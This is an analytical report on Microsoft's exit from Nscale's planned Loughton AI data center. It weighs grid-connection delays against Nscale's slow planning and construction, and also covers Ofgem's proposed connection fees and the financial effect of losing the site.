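The withdrawal left Loughton without a known customer. Microsoft had been the only one announced publicly, as EconoTimes noted, citing the Guardian.

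### What the companies have not disclosed

Microsoft has not given a reason for leaving, but several headlines attributed its exit to electricity problems. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) cited "power supply concerns", and *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) gave a similar reason. This is the obvious explanation and probably a large part of the true one, since Microsoft could not use chips that had no electricity. But the closest thing to an official explanation is Nscale's remark about the grid, and Nscale had an interest in blaming the network. Microsoft could also have doubted Nscale's ability to deliver, or needed less capacity in Britain, and used the missing grid connection to get out of the project.

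The date of the decision is also unknown. The Next Web, the technology news site that Dina writes for, reported in July 2026 that the grid could not connect Loughton in time for its opening. Microsoft may have decided to leave at any point between then and mid-October, or even before the delay became public. The timing matters to prospective shareholders because, if Microsoft gave notice before 18 September, Nscale filed its prospectus knowing that it had lost the tenant at its best-known British site.

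Neither company has said whether one paid the other. Nscale might have had to return a deposit or compensate Microsoft for the delay. Microsoft might instead have paid to leave early, if the long-stop date had not yet passed.

The companies also have not said whether Nscale had ordered the 23,040 GPUs or what will happen to them. If Nscale had ordered them, it would make sense to install them at a site that has power.

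Microsoft does not appear to have said whether its $30bn pledge still stands in full. Its statement to AFP was about the site and the partnership with Nscale. The lease would have started in 2027, so only about $1bn of the estimated $2.9bn in rent, or roughly 3% of the pledge, would have fallen due by the end of 2028. If Microsoft had planned to record the whole lease as capital spending at the start, losing Loughton would leave a larger gap, almost a fifth of the $15bn. Either sum is small enough for Microsoft to spend on other British data centers by 2028, provided it can find sites with electricity.

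## The case that the electricity grid stopped the project

Nscale blames the delay at Loughton on a "London-wide grid issue", which it presents as outside its control. By July 2026 the company had planning permission, a customer and plenty of credit, but no electricity. It could not turn to another network operator, because a single company runs the local network in each part of Britain. When the date for the supply moved from the end of 2026 to the 2030s, Nscale could no longer keep to the rest of its schedule or deliver to Microsoft on time.

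The Next Web's article *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on* went further than Nscale and argued that the problem was Britain's. It called the bottleneck "physical, not financial". Nscale had arranged a $900m credit facility shortly before the delay became public, so a lack of money does not explain why the site had no power.

There is good evidence that the grid connection was late, but much less about what the network companies had promised Nscale and when. Who is to blame largely depends on those promises.

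### How a 90 MW site gets connected

Britain's electricity network has two layers. The transmission network carries power over long distances at very high voltage, and National Grid owns it in England and Wales. Local distribution networks take power from the transmission network at large substations called grid supply points, reduce the voltage and deliver it to customers. UK Power Networks runs the local network in London and the east and south-east of England. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, plans and balances the whole system.

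A large customer can connect to either layer. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Securing grid access* that a developer applies to NESO for a direct transmission connection, at 275 kilovolts in England and Wales, or to the local company for a distribution connection. Loughton seems to have taken the local route, since UK Power Networks reportedly gave Nscale the bad news. For a site like this, the process is roughly as follows:

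1. The developer applies to UK Power Networks, stating the location, the number of megawatts and the date it wants them.
2. UK Power Networks studies whether its own cables and transformers can carry the extra load. They have to cope even when a major component fails, so the company cannot offer all the capacity that is spare on an ordinary day.
3. If the load could affect the transmission network, NESO and National Grid check that as well. They look at the grid supply point and the lines that feed it, and at the other projects waiting to use them.
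4. UK Power Networks makes an offer that sets out the capacity, the cost, the works required and a connection date. If the developer accepts, the project has a contracted place in the queue.
5. The network companies reinforce the system with larger transformers, new cables or sometimes a whole new substation. They may need land and planning consent, and they can switch off existing circuits only when the rest of the network can manage without them.
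6. UK Power Networks tests the new equipment and turns on the supply, which the industry calls energization.

The date in the offer therefore depends on construction that may not have started when the developer signs, so a company with an agreement for 90 MW can still wait years for the electricity.

The transmission check also explains how a problem could be "London-wide". The substation nearest Loughton might have had room for the data center while the lines supplying a much larger area did not. In that case, UK Power Networks could not have solved the problem by itself.

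Ninety megawatts is a lot of electricity demand to add in Loughton, a town of little more than 30,000 people. Used continuously, it would match the annual consumption of about 315,000 typical homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

### Where the bottleneck is

TechRadar reported that UK Power Networks told Nscale it could not provide the required power until the early 2030s, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). The Next Web wrote instead that National Grid had said it could not connect the site in time. Both could be right, because UK Power Networks would deal with Nscale even if the shortage was on National Grid's lines.

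Neither company appears to have said publicly which substation or line is short of capacity, or what works would fix it in the 2030s. The length of the delay suggests a transmission problem, because major transmission works can take most of a decade, while a local network company can often install a transformer or a cable within a few years. Nscale's description also suggests this, since a problem at one local substation would not affect the whole of London.

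National Grid has commented only in general terms. InternetUA reports that a spokesperson told the Guardian the company was working with NESO, local network companies and customers to speed up connections where possible. *AI data centre grid delays*, a blog post by the energy supplier Fuse Energy, quotes National Grid as committed to connecting projects "as quickly and efficiently as possible". National Grid did not explain the delay at Loughton in either statement, so Nscale remains the main source for the claim that the problem is London-wide.

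It is plausible that the grid stopped the project. About 1.7 GW of the UK's 2.4 GW of data centers are within 20 miles of London, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*, and Loughton is well within that radius. The law firm BCLP wrote in *The Energy Nexus* (2026) that grid capacity was scarce in the UK's key data center locations. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that new housing in three west London boroughs might have to wait until the 2030s for electricity, partly because data centers had taken the available capacity.

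That history helps Nscale by making a regional shortage easy to believe, but it also counts against the company, because anyone buying a data center site near London in 2024 or 2025 had reason to ask hard questions about power.

### When the warnings came

Energy executives were already worried when Microsoft joined the project. *Billions for UK data centres pose challenge for power grid* (Clarke, Macintyre and McGill, 2025) reported their warning, in the week of the September 2025 state visit, that supplying the newly announced data centers would be a challenge. In spring 2026, Loughton Town Council asked Nscale for evidence that the project would not strain the local network or raise bills, as Eastern Eye reported in *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*. The network rules largely protect existing customers, such as the town's residents, by making new customers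 wait, and Nscale had to wait.

The first public report of a delay came in July 2026. The Telegraph wrote that the grid connection would not be ready in time for a 2027 opening, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. Nscale began looking for another source of power. In August, Data Centre Review still described the company as trying to keep the project on track for 2027.

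The delay had become much longer by 29 September, when Euronews reported that the site might have to wait until the 2030s for enough power. TechRadar published Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026) on 3 October, and the Guardian had also covered the story by then. Ingham credited the Telegraph's story of 18 October with revealing the 2030s date, but it had already been public for almost three weeks.

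It is unclear what changed between July and September. UK Power Networks may first have told Nscale only that 2027 was impossible and then worked out a realistic date. Or it may have given the 2030s date at the start, and the first reports left it out. The length of the delay matters because Nscale could have bridged a gap of a year or so with temporary equipment, but a gap of four years or more requires what amounts to a small power station, with its own fuel supply and permits.

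The timing fits the grid explanation for Microsoft's exit fairly well. News of the withdrawal came 19 days after the first of these reports of a 2030s date, and a customer prepared to tolerate a short delay would have had to reconsider on learning of a long one. But Microsoft has not said when it decided to withdraw, so the order of the news reports is only weak evidence about the order of events.

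### Whether Nscale ever had a firm offer

In the summer of 2026, news outlets gave three incompatible accounts of Nscale's right to electricity. The Next Web wrote that Nscale had won a 90 MW connection and then learned that the power would be late. The startup news site Sifted described the site as "still awaiting" a 90 MW connection. The Energy Mag, summarizing the Telegraph, wrote that Nscale "expects to obtain" 90 MW.

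If Nscale had a signed offer, it would be natural to say both that it had won the connection and that it was waiting for it. "Expects to obtain" is harder to reconcile with a signed offer, because it suggests that Nscale had no agreement yet. But the wording may not be strong evidence, because The Next Web relied on Sifted for its account of the delay and The Energy Mag's article was partly machine-written.

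Nscale's own announcement in January 2025 is a little more informative, because the phrase "power allocation" suggests a contractual right. But Nscale did not say who had granted it, whether it already covered the full 90 MW or when the electricity would arrive. The site had outline planning approval from 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. A previous owner could also have applied for the grid connection, and Nscale could have acquired the agreement with the land. Investors often secure connections so that they can sell the sites to data center companies.

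Nscale most likely held, or had taken over, some kind of agreement for up to 90 MW, with a date that depended on reinforcement works, though no public document confirms this. There is also no public sign that the capacity was "firm", meaning available to the customer at all times. Network companies sometimes offer a flexible connection sooner if they can cut the supply when the system is under strain. A company renting out expensive chips around the clock would find a flexible connection less attractive, but might prefer it to no connection.

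The strength of this case depends largely on who set the original date. If UK Power Networks had signed an agreement to supply the site by the end of 2026 and then delayed it by four years or more, Nscale would have a strong case that the network let it down, since a developer has to be able to plan around a contracted date. If the end of 2026 was only Nscale's hope, or an early estimate that it treated as settled, the company took a risk and lost. Ingham, who reported the 2026 date, does not attribute it to UK Power Networks.

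The reports also disagree about whether the site could have had a smaller supply earlier. Patrizio wrote that grid officials did not expect to supply power to the site until the 2030s, which implies that it could not. Euronews wrote of "enough power" and InternetUA described a shortfall against the full 90 MW, both of which allow for a smaller supply. Loughton could have opened with 50 MW, which would have run Microsoft's 23,040 chips. If UK Power Networks could have provided that much by 2027, the grid would not explain why the first stage failed. It probably could not, because Nscale and Microsoft both had good reason to accept such an offer. If it offered only 20 MW, for example, Nscale could still have built a smaller data center, but not the one Microsoft had agreed to lease.

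### The national queue

Loughton's delay was typical of projects trying to connect to the grid at that time. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, and the law firms that follow it have published several figures for the queue. These figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 41 GW to 125 GW | Growth in all contracted demand between November 2024 and June 2025 |
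| At least 80 GW | The part of the 125 GW that comes from data centers |
| 73 GW | The capacity sought by 315 data center projects in the transmission queue |
| 11 GW | All demand due to connect before 2030 |
| 45 GW | Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025, for comparison |

"Contracted demand" means demand from projects that have accepted a connection offer. Ofgem used the looser word "applications" when it published the 125 GW figure, but Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) describes the figure as contracted demand. It includes factories, vehicle charging sites and other large users as well as data centers.

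Energy Live News gives two figures for data centers, 80 GW and 73 GW, without explaining the difference. Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026) describes the 73 GW as the data centers in the transmission queue, so the larger figure may include some that are connecting through local networks. Slaughter and May treats the 73 GW as part of the growth since November 2024, which would leave about 7 GW of older projects. By either figure, requests for data centers alone came to more than one and a half times the country's peak electricity demand.

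The UK government says that the queue for demand connections to the transmission network grew by 460% in the six months to June 2025. That cannot refer to the 125 GW total, because the queue would have had to start at about 22 GW, and Ofgem had already counted 41 GW in November 2024. The government was probably counting only projects that connect directly to the transmission network, or starting from a different date.

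If only 11 GW of the 125 GW of demand is due to connect before 2030, more than 90% has a date in 2030 or later, so a 2030s date for Loughton was normal. *The New Race for Power*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, refers to waits of seven or eight years, and the UK government refers to waits of up to 15. A project that applied in 2024 and waited seven or eight years would connect in 2031 or 2032, about when Nscale expects its supply.

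Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) explains that some investors apply hoping to get an early connection date and sell the site to a data center operator. Projects with money and customers wait behind them. Nscale could reasonably say that its project was one of these, at least until Microsoft left.

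A long national queue does not prove that speculators delayed Loughton. Projects in the north of England do not compete with it for capacity at a substation in Essex. If Nscale or a previous owner had secured a place before the surge, later applicants should not normally have overtaken it. The surge explains the delay best if the Loughton application was made late, or if earlier projects had already claimed the region's spare capacity. Nscale has not disclosed when the site joined the queue.

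The queue was already long when Nscale announced its plans in January 2025. Contracted demand was 41 GW in November 2024, nearly as much as the country's peak use, though Nscale could not have predicted that the total would triple within months.

### Queue reform and the proposed fee

Ofgem, NESO and the energy department are trying to shorten the queue in three ways, which they call "Curate", "Plan" and "Connect". Slaughter and May summarizes these as removing projects unlikely to be built, prioritizing strategically important ones, and providing better routes to a connection. Ofgem asked for initial views in February 2026, according to CMS's *Proposed data centre connection reforms*, and on 29 July, the same month Loughton's delay became public, it published detailed proposals for removing weak data center projects.

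The main proposal is a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. It would apply to data centers of 40 MW or more that connect to the transmission network, and to those on local networks that are large enough to need a transmission assessment. The developer would provide security for the full amount on accepting a "Gate 2" connection offer, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. It would get the security back when the site was switched on, and lose the money if the project left the queue or fell too far behind. For Loughton's 90 MW the range would be:

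90 × £237,500 = £21.4m

90 × £712,500 = £64.1m

The first stage alone would still be above the threshold, and 50 MW would require between £11.9m and £35.6m.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, Ofgem set the range at 2.5% to 7.5% of a data center's average capital cost. That implies an average of £9.5m per megawatt, or £855m for a 90 MW site. Loughton would cost much more than that with its chips included, so Ofgem's average probably covers little more than the building and its electrical and cooling equipment. The fee would be between 1% and 3% of the £2bn usually quoted for Loughton.

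A company that finishes its project gets this money back, so its real cost is tying up cash or paying a bank for a guarantee. That cost could still be significant for a project that has to wait until the 2030s. The fee is meant to be a much heavier burden for a speculator, who may have no customer, no construction loan and no intention of building.

Ofgem wants to charge the proposed fee to existing projects as well as new ones, except those due to be switched on within six months of its introduction. Slaughter and May points out that, as drafted, developers would get no refund if the transmission company pushed back the connection date. If the rules cover Loughton's agreement, Nscale would have to put at least £21m at risk to keep its place. It would lose that money if it gave up after another delay it had not caused, or if it found another source of power and abandoned the grid connection.

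Ofgem also proposed new progress checks for data centers with an IT load of at least 10 MW. Within six months of signing a connection offer, a developer would need either to have a likely customer or to certify that it would use the capacity itself. It would later have to order equipment and prove that it had the money and skills to finish. If it planned to sell the site or bring in another operator, it would also need a binding commitment from a customer, and Ofgem's preferred minimum is 20% of the computing capacity for a year. Nscale intends to operate Loughton itself, so it would probably keep its place in the connection queue if it lost Microsoft, but it would find the financial check harder to pass.

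The consultation closed on 16 September 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May expected a decision later in the year, but Ofgem does not appear to have announced one by early December. The firm thinks the measures would shrink the queue but doubts they would remove only weak projects, because some serious developers could not afford to put up so much money so early. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says Ofgem has proposed a grace period and some limited exemptions, which might help a few of these developers.

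The reforms could not have saved the original schedule. Even a fee introduced in early 2026 would have taken time to push projects out of the queue, and the network companies would then have had to restudy the rest. The reforms could still bring Loughton's connection date forward if the departing projects were going to use the same transmission equipment, but they will not help much if the area needs new lines or transformers regardless of who leaves.

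### Whether other London projects got power

Google opened a data center in Hertfordshire in the same week that Microsoft announced its part in Loughton, as Clarke and colleagues noted. Google's site, at Waltham Cross, is only five or six miles from Nscale's. It shows that the network could supply a large new data center in the area, at least for a developer that arranged its supply early enough. Google had begun construction by January 2024, before the surge in the queue for grid connections and a year before Nscale announced Loughton.

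Google's success is consistent with Nscale's account, because one project may take the last available capacity in an area, leaving the next applicant to wait for grid reinforcement. The two sites may also depend on different grid supply points, in which case the comparison has little value.

Nscale's predicament is common among developers. Developers of more than 100 British projects were considering gas generation while they waited for grid connections, according to The Next Web. Sifted cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 26% of data center capacity was delayed in 2025. Neither figure is specific to London.

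A proper test would compare the connection dates given to sites of similar size in and around north-east London that applied at about the same time. If they all have to wait until the 2030s, Nscale's description of the problem is right. If some are due to connect in 2027 or 2028, Loughton's place in the queue, the choice of connection or the handling of the application must have mattered. NESO and UK Power Networks are best placed to make that comparison, but neither appears to have published one.

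On the available evidence, the grid best explains why Loughton could not open in 2027 as Microsoft's supercomputer. It probably would have stopped any developer with the same site and place in the queue. It does not explain why Nscale had already missed its first opening date of late 2026. Data Centre Review attributed that delay to planning, while Eastern Eye attributed it to a wait for newer Nvidia chips.

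## The case that Loughton was promised before it was ready

Nscale had postponed Loughton's opening before anyone reported a problem with the grid. Critics argue that Nscale was less than eight months old when it announced a completion date for a building that did not exist, on land that another business was still using, and that ministers repeated the date without checking it. If they are right, the plan was failing before the electricity shortage ended it.

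The Guardian made this case most prominently, in an investigation published in March 2026. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the newspaper found that the Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard 14 months after the government said Nscale had signed a contract to build there. It described the data center industry as "riddled" with "phantom investments".

Raj Abrol, chief executive of the AI company Galytix, told Capacity that phantom investments "could undermine the credibility of major programmes". Patrick Sullivan, who runs the think tank Parliament Street, called for a public inquiry into "how this money was allocated". There is no sign that the state gave Loughton any money, so Sullivan's complaint does not fit it well. Abrol's warning is more relevant because ministers had put their own credibility behind Nscale.

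Some of the trade press was also skeptical. Data Centre Review called the original timeline "always ambitious", citing a shortage of construction skills and the state of the site. In September 2026 the technology news site The Information published *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*, which describes the company as "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race", though a fast-growing one.

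The technology department rejected the Guardian's claims. It replied that British AI had attracted more than £100bn of private investment since the government took office, which is not evidence about Loughton. But Capacity reports that the department also acknowledged there was no contract for Nscale's $2.5bn investment, and said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

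The department may have conceded less than it seems. The government's original claim was about a contract to build the data center, and Nscale could have signed one that didn't cover the whole $2.5bn. On 10 March 2026 an MP asked specifically about the Loughton contract, and Narayan left it to Nscale to answer. Nscale does not appear to have named a builder or described such a contract.

### The land and the first permission

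The scaffolding yard belonged to Alandale Scaffolding. It is on Langston Road, a commercial street that also has a hotel, a shopping park and a BMW dealership.

A data center was proposed there before Nscale existed. Alandale itself had applied to build one, according to *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London* (Oladimeji, 2023). Alandale proposed a three-story building of 185,150 square feet with rooftop cooling equipment and its own electrical substation. It did not name a user or state how much power the building would need, but it gave the site's power supply as one reason for choosing it. The application's reference number, EPF/1165/22, indicates that it dates from 2022, about two years before Nscale was incorporated.

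Epping Forest District Council, which decides planning applications in Loughton, granted outline permission in 2024, which settles whether a developer may build but leaves some details for later. The council approved the building's access, layout and scale, and left its appearance and landscaping for a second application.

Nscale therefore had a better starting point than "scaffolding yard" suggests. When it announced the project in January 2025, it said it had acquired the site, as Data Center Map's *Nscale Loughton* records, and the council had already accepted a data center there. Nscale did not give a purchase date or price. The scaffolding business was still there 14 months later, but the sale had not necessarily fallen through, because buyers of development land often let the seller stay until construction starts.

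### The larger building

The permission was for a smaller building than Nscale wanted. In early 2026 the district council received three more applications for the site, listed in Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 16 March 2026* (2026). One was to replace the approved plans with plans for a larger building. The other two were for approval of the surface water drainage and of the appearance and landscaping.

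The timing of these applications is some of the best evidence for the critics. The district council seems to number applications in order through the year, and these three are numbered between 365 and 404. Plota's *1, Langston Road, Loughton, IG10 3SD*, a page on a neighboring property, shows that the council received number 629 on 26 March. The three data center applications therefore probably arrived in late February, about 13 months after Nscale announced the project and less than a year before it was supposed to open.

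Loughton Town Council said the new design was 50% taller, with an 8% larger footprint and 55% more volume. It also said that "capacity" had risen by 50%, but didn't explain what it was measuring. Eastern Eye's *Essex officials warn Microsoft-backed supercomputer could strain local grid* took this to mean electricity and described the 50 MW project as 50% larger than the original proposal, which would have been about 33 MW. Data Centre Review referred to "internal capacity", which could mean space for equipment.

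If Eastern Eye is right, Nscale advertised 50 MW in January 2025 for a site with permission for a much smaller data center. Any grid application for the original building might also have been too small. But Alandale's application did not state a power capacity, so the 33 MW figure may come only from a misreading of the town council's percentage.

### Objections and approval

The town council can comment on planning applications but cannot decide them. On 16 March it objected to all three, arguing that such large changes required a completely new application. It wanted evidence about the electricity supply and assurances about water for cooling, wildlife, noise and light. It also complained that the new plans had less tree screening.

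The district council allowed the larger building anyway, without requiring a new application. It had given approval by 20 July, according to Loughton Town Council's *Minutes of the Meeting held on Monday 20 July 2026* (2026). If the application did arrive in late February, approval took less than five months. Local opposition therefore explains little of the delay. If Nscale had applied in early 2025, soon after announcing the project, it would probably have had an answer that summer.

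Opposition grew during 2026. Thirty-four members of the public attended the July meeting, and the town council noted a petition of more than 2,000 signatures, supported by the local MP, Neil Hudson. By early December, *BAN DATA CENTRES WITHIN 10 MILES OF EPPING FOREST* (Anderson, 2026) had 10,775 signatures against three proposed data centers, including Loughton. Anderson says nobody carried out an environmental impact assessment for the Loughton site. That may be a fair criticism of the planning process, but it does not explain why Nscale missed its dates.

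### Whether building work began

Responding to the scaffolding-yard story in spring 2026, an Nscale spokesperson said that site investigation and permit work were under way and that construction should begin in the second quarter, according to Data Centre Review.

That quarter ended on 30 June. Three weeks later, the developer was still asking the district council to approve its arrangements for archaeology and building security, two conditions of the planning permission. Plota also lists an undated application to settle the condition on contaminated land. Councils usually want archaeology and contamination dealt with before anyone digs foundations. The developer also needed approval for the building's appearance and landscaping before it could start, and the July minutes do not show whether it had that approval.

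There is no public sign that construction began in the second quarter or since. Surveys, design work and equipment orders may have happened out of view. But it seems very unlikely that Nscale had even half-built a data center at Loughton when the grid delay became public in July.

### The promised dates

| Date given | Source of the date | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | UK government | 2026 |
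| 13 January 2025 | Nscale | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 16 September 2025 | Nscale | No opening date; chips due in the first quarter of 2027 |
| March 2026 | Computer Weekly, reporting Nscale's funding round | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Nscale | Second quarter of 2027, which some reports called "early 2027" |
| July 2026 | Press reports of the grid delay | Later than planned in 2027, with no new date |
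| From late September 2026 | Press reports of the grid delay | 2030s |

The 2030s date is for the grid connection. Nscale has not announced a new opening date of its own.

The original schedule was tight. In January 2025, the end of 2026 was less than 24 months away, and a conventional building usually takes 24 to 36 months to complete. With prefabricated modules, Nscale could perhaps have opened a first stage on time if it had started quickly.

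Nscale gave a different explanation for missing 2026, saying it had changed the schedule to install Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. Waiting is sensible, because a customer paying for several years of computing would often prefer newer chips, but the switch probably explains only a few months of the delay. In September 2025 Nscale still planned to use GB300s and already expected them in the first quarter of 2027, so the Microsoft machine had slipped into 2027 before the switch to Vera Rubin.

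Nscale could have chosen newer chips and still been late with the building. In March 2026 it had no building at Loughton and was still waiting for permission to enlarge the one it planned, so it would have struggled to open by December whichever chips it used.

### Nscale's record elsewhere

Critics can also point to delays at Nscale's flagship site in Norway. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that the site was six months behind schedule in October 2026, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running. The first stage of Loughton was to have almost eight times the capacity then running at the Norwegian site.

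Dina does not say which Norwegian site this is. The 30 MW matches Glomfjord, where Nscale uses modular units and hydroelectric power. But "flagship" sounds more like Narvik, where Nscale plans to start with 230 MW, and the 30 MW could be an early stage of that. Computer Weekly reported in March that Glomfjord already had 30 MW and was operating. If Glomfjord is the late site, Nscale or its publicists had counted capacity that was mostly not running seven months later.

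In Dina's article, Nscale responds to questions about Loughton and its relationship with Microsoft but not about the six-month delay in Norway, and the article gives no cause for that delay. Six months is also not extraordinary in an industry where about a quarter of planned capacity was running late in 2025.

Most of Nscale's other large projects are too early to judge. Computer Weekly listed a Texas project starting in the third quarter of 2027 and a smaller deployment in Iceland during 2026. Nscale also had capacity in leased space in Slough, Iceland, North Carolina and two more places in Norway. These sites show that Nscale can install and run GPUs, but a new building in Essex would have required it to manage a planning application, a construction contract and a high-voltage connection, which it had not previously done in Britain.

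The Next Web took a more favorable view of Nscale, noting that its headcount had grown by 121% in the first half of 2026, on top of the new credit facility. This is good evidence that Nscale was not too poor or too small to build Loughton in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence that it was ready in January 2025, when it chose the opening date. The rapid hiring also meant that many of its staff were new to their jobs.

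### Did the grid or the developer cause the delay?

The order of events favors the critics, at least for the first delay. If the grid had been the only problem, the project should have stayed roughly on schedule until Nscale learned about the grid problem. But by September 2025 Nscale expected the chips in 2027, and by spring 2026 it had moved the opening to 2027. The first public reports of a grid problem, including Pratty's *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026), didn't appear until 13 July.

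UK Power Networks may have warned Nscale privately much earlier, in which case the grid could have caused the first delay as well. But Nscale would then have publicly blamed the delay on newer chips while knowing about a more serious obstacle, which would give people less reason to trust its dates.

Microsoft's behavior is better evidence for the grid explanation. If it had left Loughton because it lost confidence in Nscale as a builder, it would probably have tried to reduce its other commitments to the company too. But when it confirmed its exit on 19 October, its spokesperson told AFP that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. Microsoft had also signed a letter of intent for an Nscale campus in West Virginia, according to Dina. It kept other Nscale sites that are months late, so it seems to have left Loughton because the site would have no power before the 2030s.

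This is limited evidence, because Microsoft may have had no right to cancel over a six-month delay, and it is unclear whether the late capacity in Norway was for Microsoft at all. The critics also do not need to show that Microsoft distrusted Nscale in general, since they could accept that Nscale was a good enough supplier in Texas and still say that it had promised Loughton too early.

Progress on the site should be the most direct test of whether Loughton was promised too early. A developer that expected electricity at the end of 2026, or even in mid-2027, should have been well into construction by July 2026, but Nscale was still clearing planning conditions. The critics would predict this, although a developer that doubted its power supply might also have delayed construction on purpose to avoid paying for a building it could not use. Nscale has not said that it did this, and its statement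 in the spring that it expected construction to start within months suggests that it did not.

By a rough calculation, even if the full power supply had been available on time, a conventional building started in August 2026 would have been finished between August 2028 and August 2029, one to two years after the date Nscale gave in the spring. Modules might have allowed part of the site to open sooner. If Nscale had finished the building on time but the grid connection was still due in the 2030s, the data center would have had no grid power for at least two and a half years after the second quarter of 2027.

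Nscale's slow start probably made the 2026 date impossible and the 2027 date very doubtful. The wait until the 2030s is due to the grid, and it gave Microsoft a much stronger reason to leave than a late building would have. The Energy Mag reported in July that Nscale had planning permission, so by then planning was no longer the main obstacle.

Nscale's connection agreement is not public, so the two explanations cannot be fully separated. If the agreement provided for power by the end of 2026, the critics' case is mainly about slow construction. If it did not, the grid delay is also part of their case, because the company and the government announced an opening date without knowing when the site would have electricity. It would also help to know when UK Power Networks first warned Nscale, because that would show whether the company was already waiting for power when it said it was waiting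 for chips.

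## The case that losing one site changes little

Microsoft and Nscale both describe Loughton as a small part of a continuing partnership, and Nscale's investor Aker has also played down the loss. All three companies have an interest in reassuring investors, but a person familiar with the matter also told AFP that Loughton was only a small portion of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg. The figures for those agreements support this. It is harder to argue that the loss changes little for Nscale's finances or its British plans.

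### What Microsoft still has with Nscale

| Site | Microsoft's agreement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | About 104,000 GB300 chips | Contract |
| Narvik, Norway | About 52,000 GB300 chips | Contract |
| Sines, Portugal | About 12,600 GB300 chips | Contract |
| Sines, second agreement | More than 66,000 Rubin chips | Contract |
| West Virginia | Up to 1.35 GW of Vera Rubin systems | Letter of intent |
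| Loughton | 23,040 GB300 chips | Ended by October 2026 |

Loughton was one of four sites in the reported $24bn deal of October 2025, along with Texas, Narvik and the first Sines installation. The second Sines agreement and the West Virginia letter came later. Nscale will also invest €695m in shared infrastructure and a second building of 200 MW at Sines, according to Data Centre Review.

Loughton accounted for 12% of the chips in the 2025 deal. If the Rubin chips at Sines are additional to that deal, as they appear to be, Loughton's share falls to about 9%. Either figure can fairly be called a "small portion".

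Nscale's planned West Virginia campus makes its relationship with Microsoft look much larger, but Microsoft has made no firm commitment there beyond a letter of intent. The first phase of the campus could be 27 times the size of Loughton's first stage, and Nscale plans to spend more than $20bn on it. A letter of intent normally records what two companies hope to agree, and either can usually withdraw before signing a full contract. Microsoft's firm commitments therefore cover three sites. They do not include a second phase in Texas, since Nscale has withdrawn its claim that Microsoft held an option on one.

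Nscale designed the Narvik campus for 230 MW, but at Loughton's ratio of power to chips, Microsoft's 52,000 GB300s would need only about 113 MW. The remaining capacity may be for other customers or later expansion.

Wheatley reported that the sites in Texas, Portugal and Norway were still believed to be on track when Microsoft left Loughton. He also reported cooling leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire at a Norwegian site, which he seems to treat as separate from the one in Microsoft's deal. If the two sites are separate, Microsoft has not yet had to decide whether to accept a long delay at any of its three remaining sites. The report that Texas is on track is also weak reassurance, because the first capacity there is not due until the third quarter of 2027.

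### Whether Nscale's contract total included Loughton

Microsoft and Anthropic together accounted for up to $88.4bn, or 85%, of Nscale's $103.4bn of contracts at 31 August 2026. Rijo puts Anthropic's share at up to $44.6bn, which leaves about $43.8bn for Microsoft and $15bn for other customers.

Microsoft's part had therefore grown by almost $20bn since the 2025 deal. The second Sines agreement probably does not explain all of that. At the $125,000 per chip implied by the 2025 deal, 66,000 chips would bring in $8.3bn. Rubin chips should rent for more than GB300s, but they would have to rent for well over twice as much to explain the whole increase, which would be surprising. Either Microsoft has signed for capacity beyond the agreements listed above, or the reported $24bn was too low.

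It is impossible to tell from the totals whether Nscale counted Loughton, but the answer would make little difference. Loughton's estimated rent of $2.9bn is less than 7% of Microsoft's part of the total. If Nscale did include it, removing it leaves $100.5bn, and the two largest customers still account for 85% of that.

### What the loss means for Nscale's finances

Nscale lost $1.02bn in the first half of 2026, more than seven times its revenue of $140.6m, according to *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge* (Holloway, 2026). Its direct costs alone exceeded its revenue, at $189.6m before equipment depreciation.

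The company was growing very quickly, though. Revenue in the same half of 2025 had been only $10.4m. Subtracting the half-year figures from those for nine months gives revenue of about $167m in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined. The loss for the quarter was about $670m, or roughly $4 for every dollar of revenue. Losses on this scale mean Nscale depends on outside money to finish what it has promised. They don't show that the business will fail, because a company building data centers usually spends heavily before its customers start paying.

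Loughton would have brought in an estimated $500m a year. That is less than 3% of the $18bn a year that Nscale would earn if it delivered all its contracts, but well above the $307.5m it earned from all its customers in the first nine months of 2026.

Nscale would have kept very little of that rent as profit. Even if it could own chips as cheaply as the largest cloud companies do, its estimated margin was only $0.19 per chip per hour. For the whole first stage that comes to:

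23,040 × $0.19 × 8,760 hours = about $38m a year.

Slightly higher costs would eliminate the margin. Nscale also no longer has to borrow the $1.5bn or so that the first stage would probably have cost. If it can install the chips somewhere else, or had not yet ordered them, losing Microsoft at Loughton could do almost no direct financial damage. This is the best argument for Nscale's position, although it relies on rough estimates of rent and cost.

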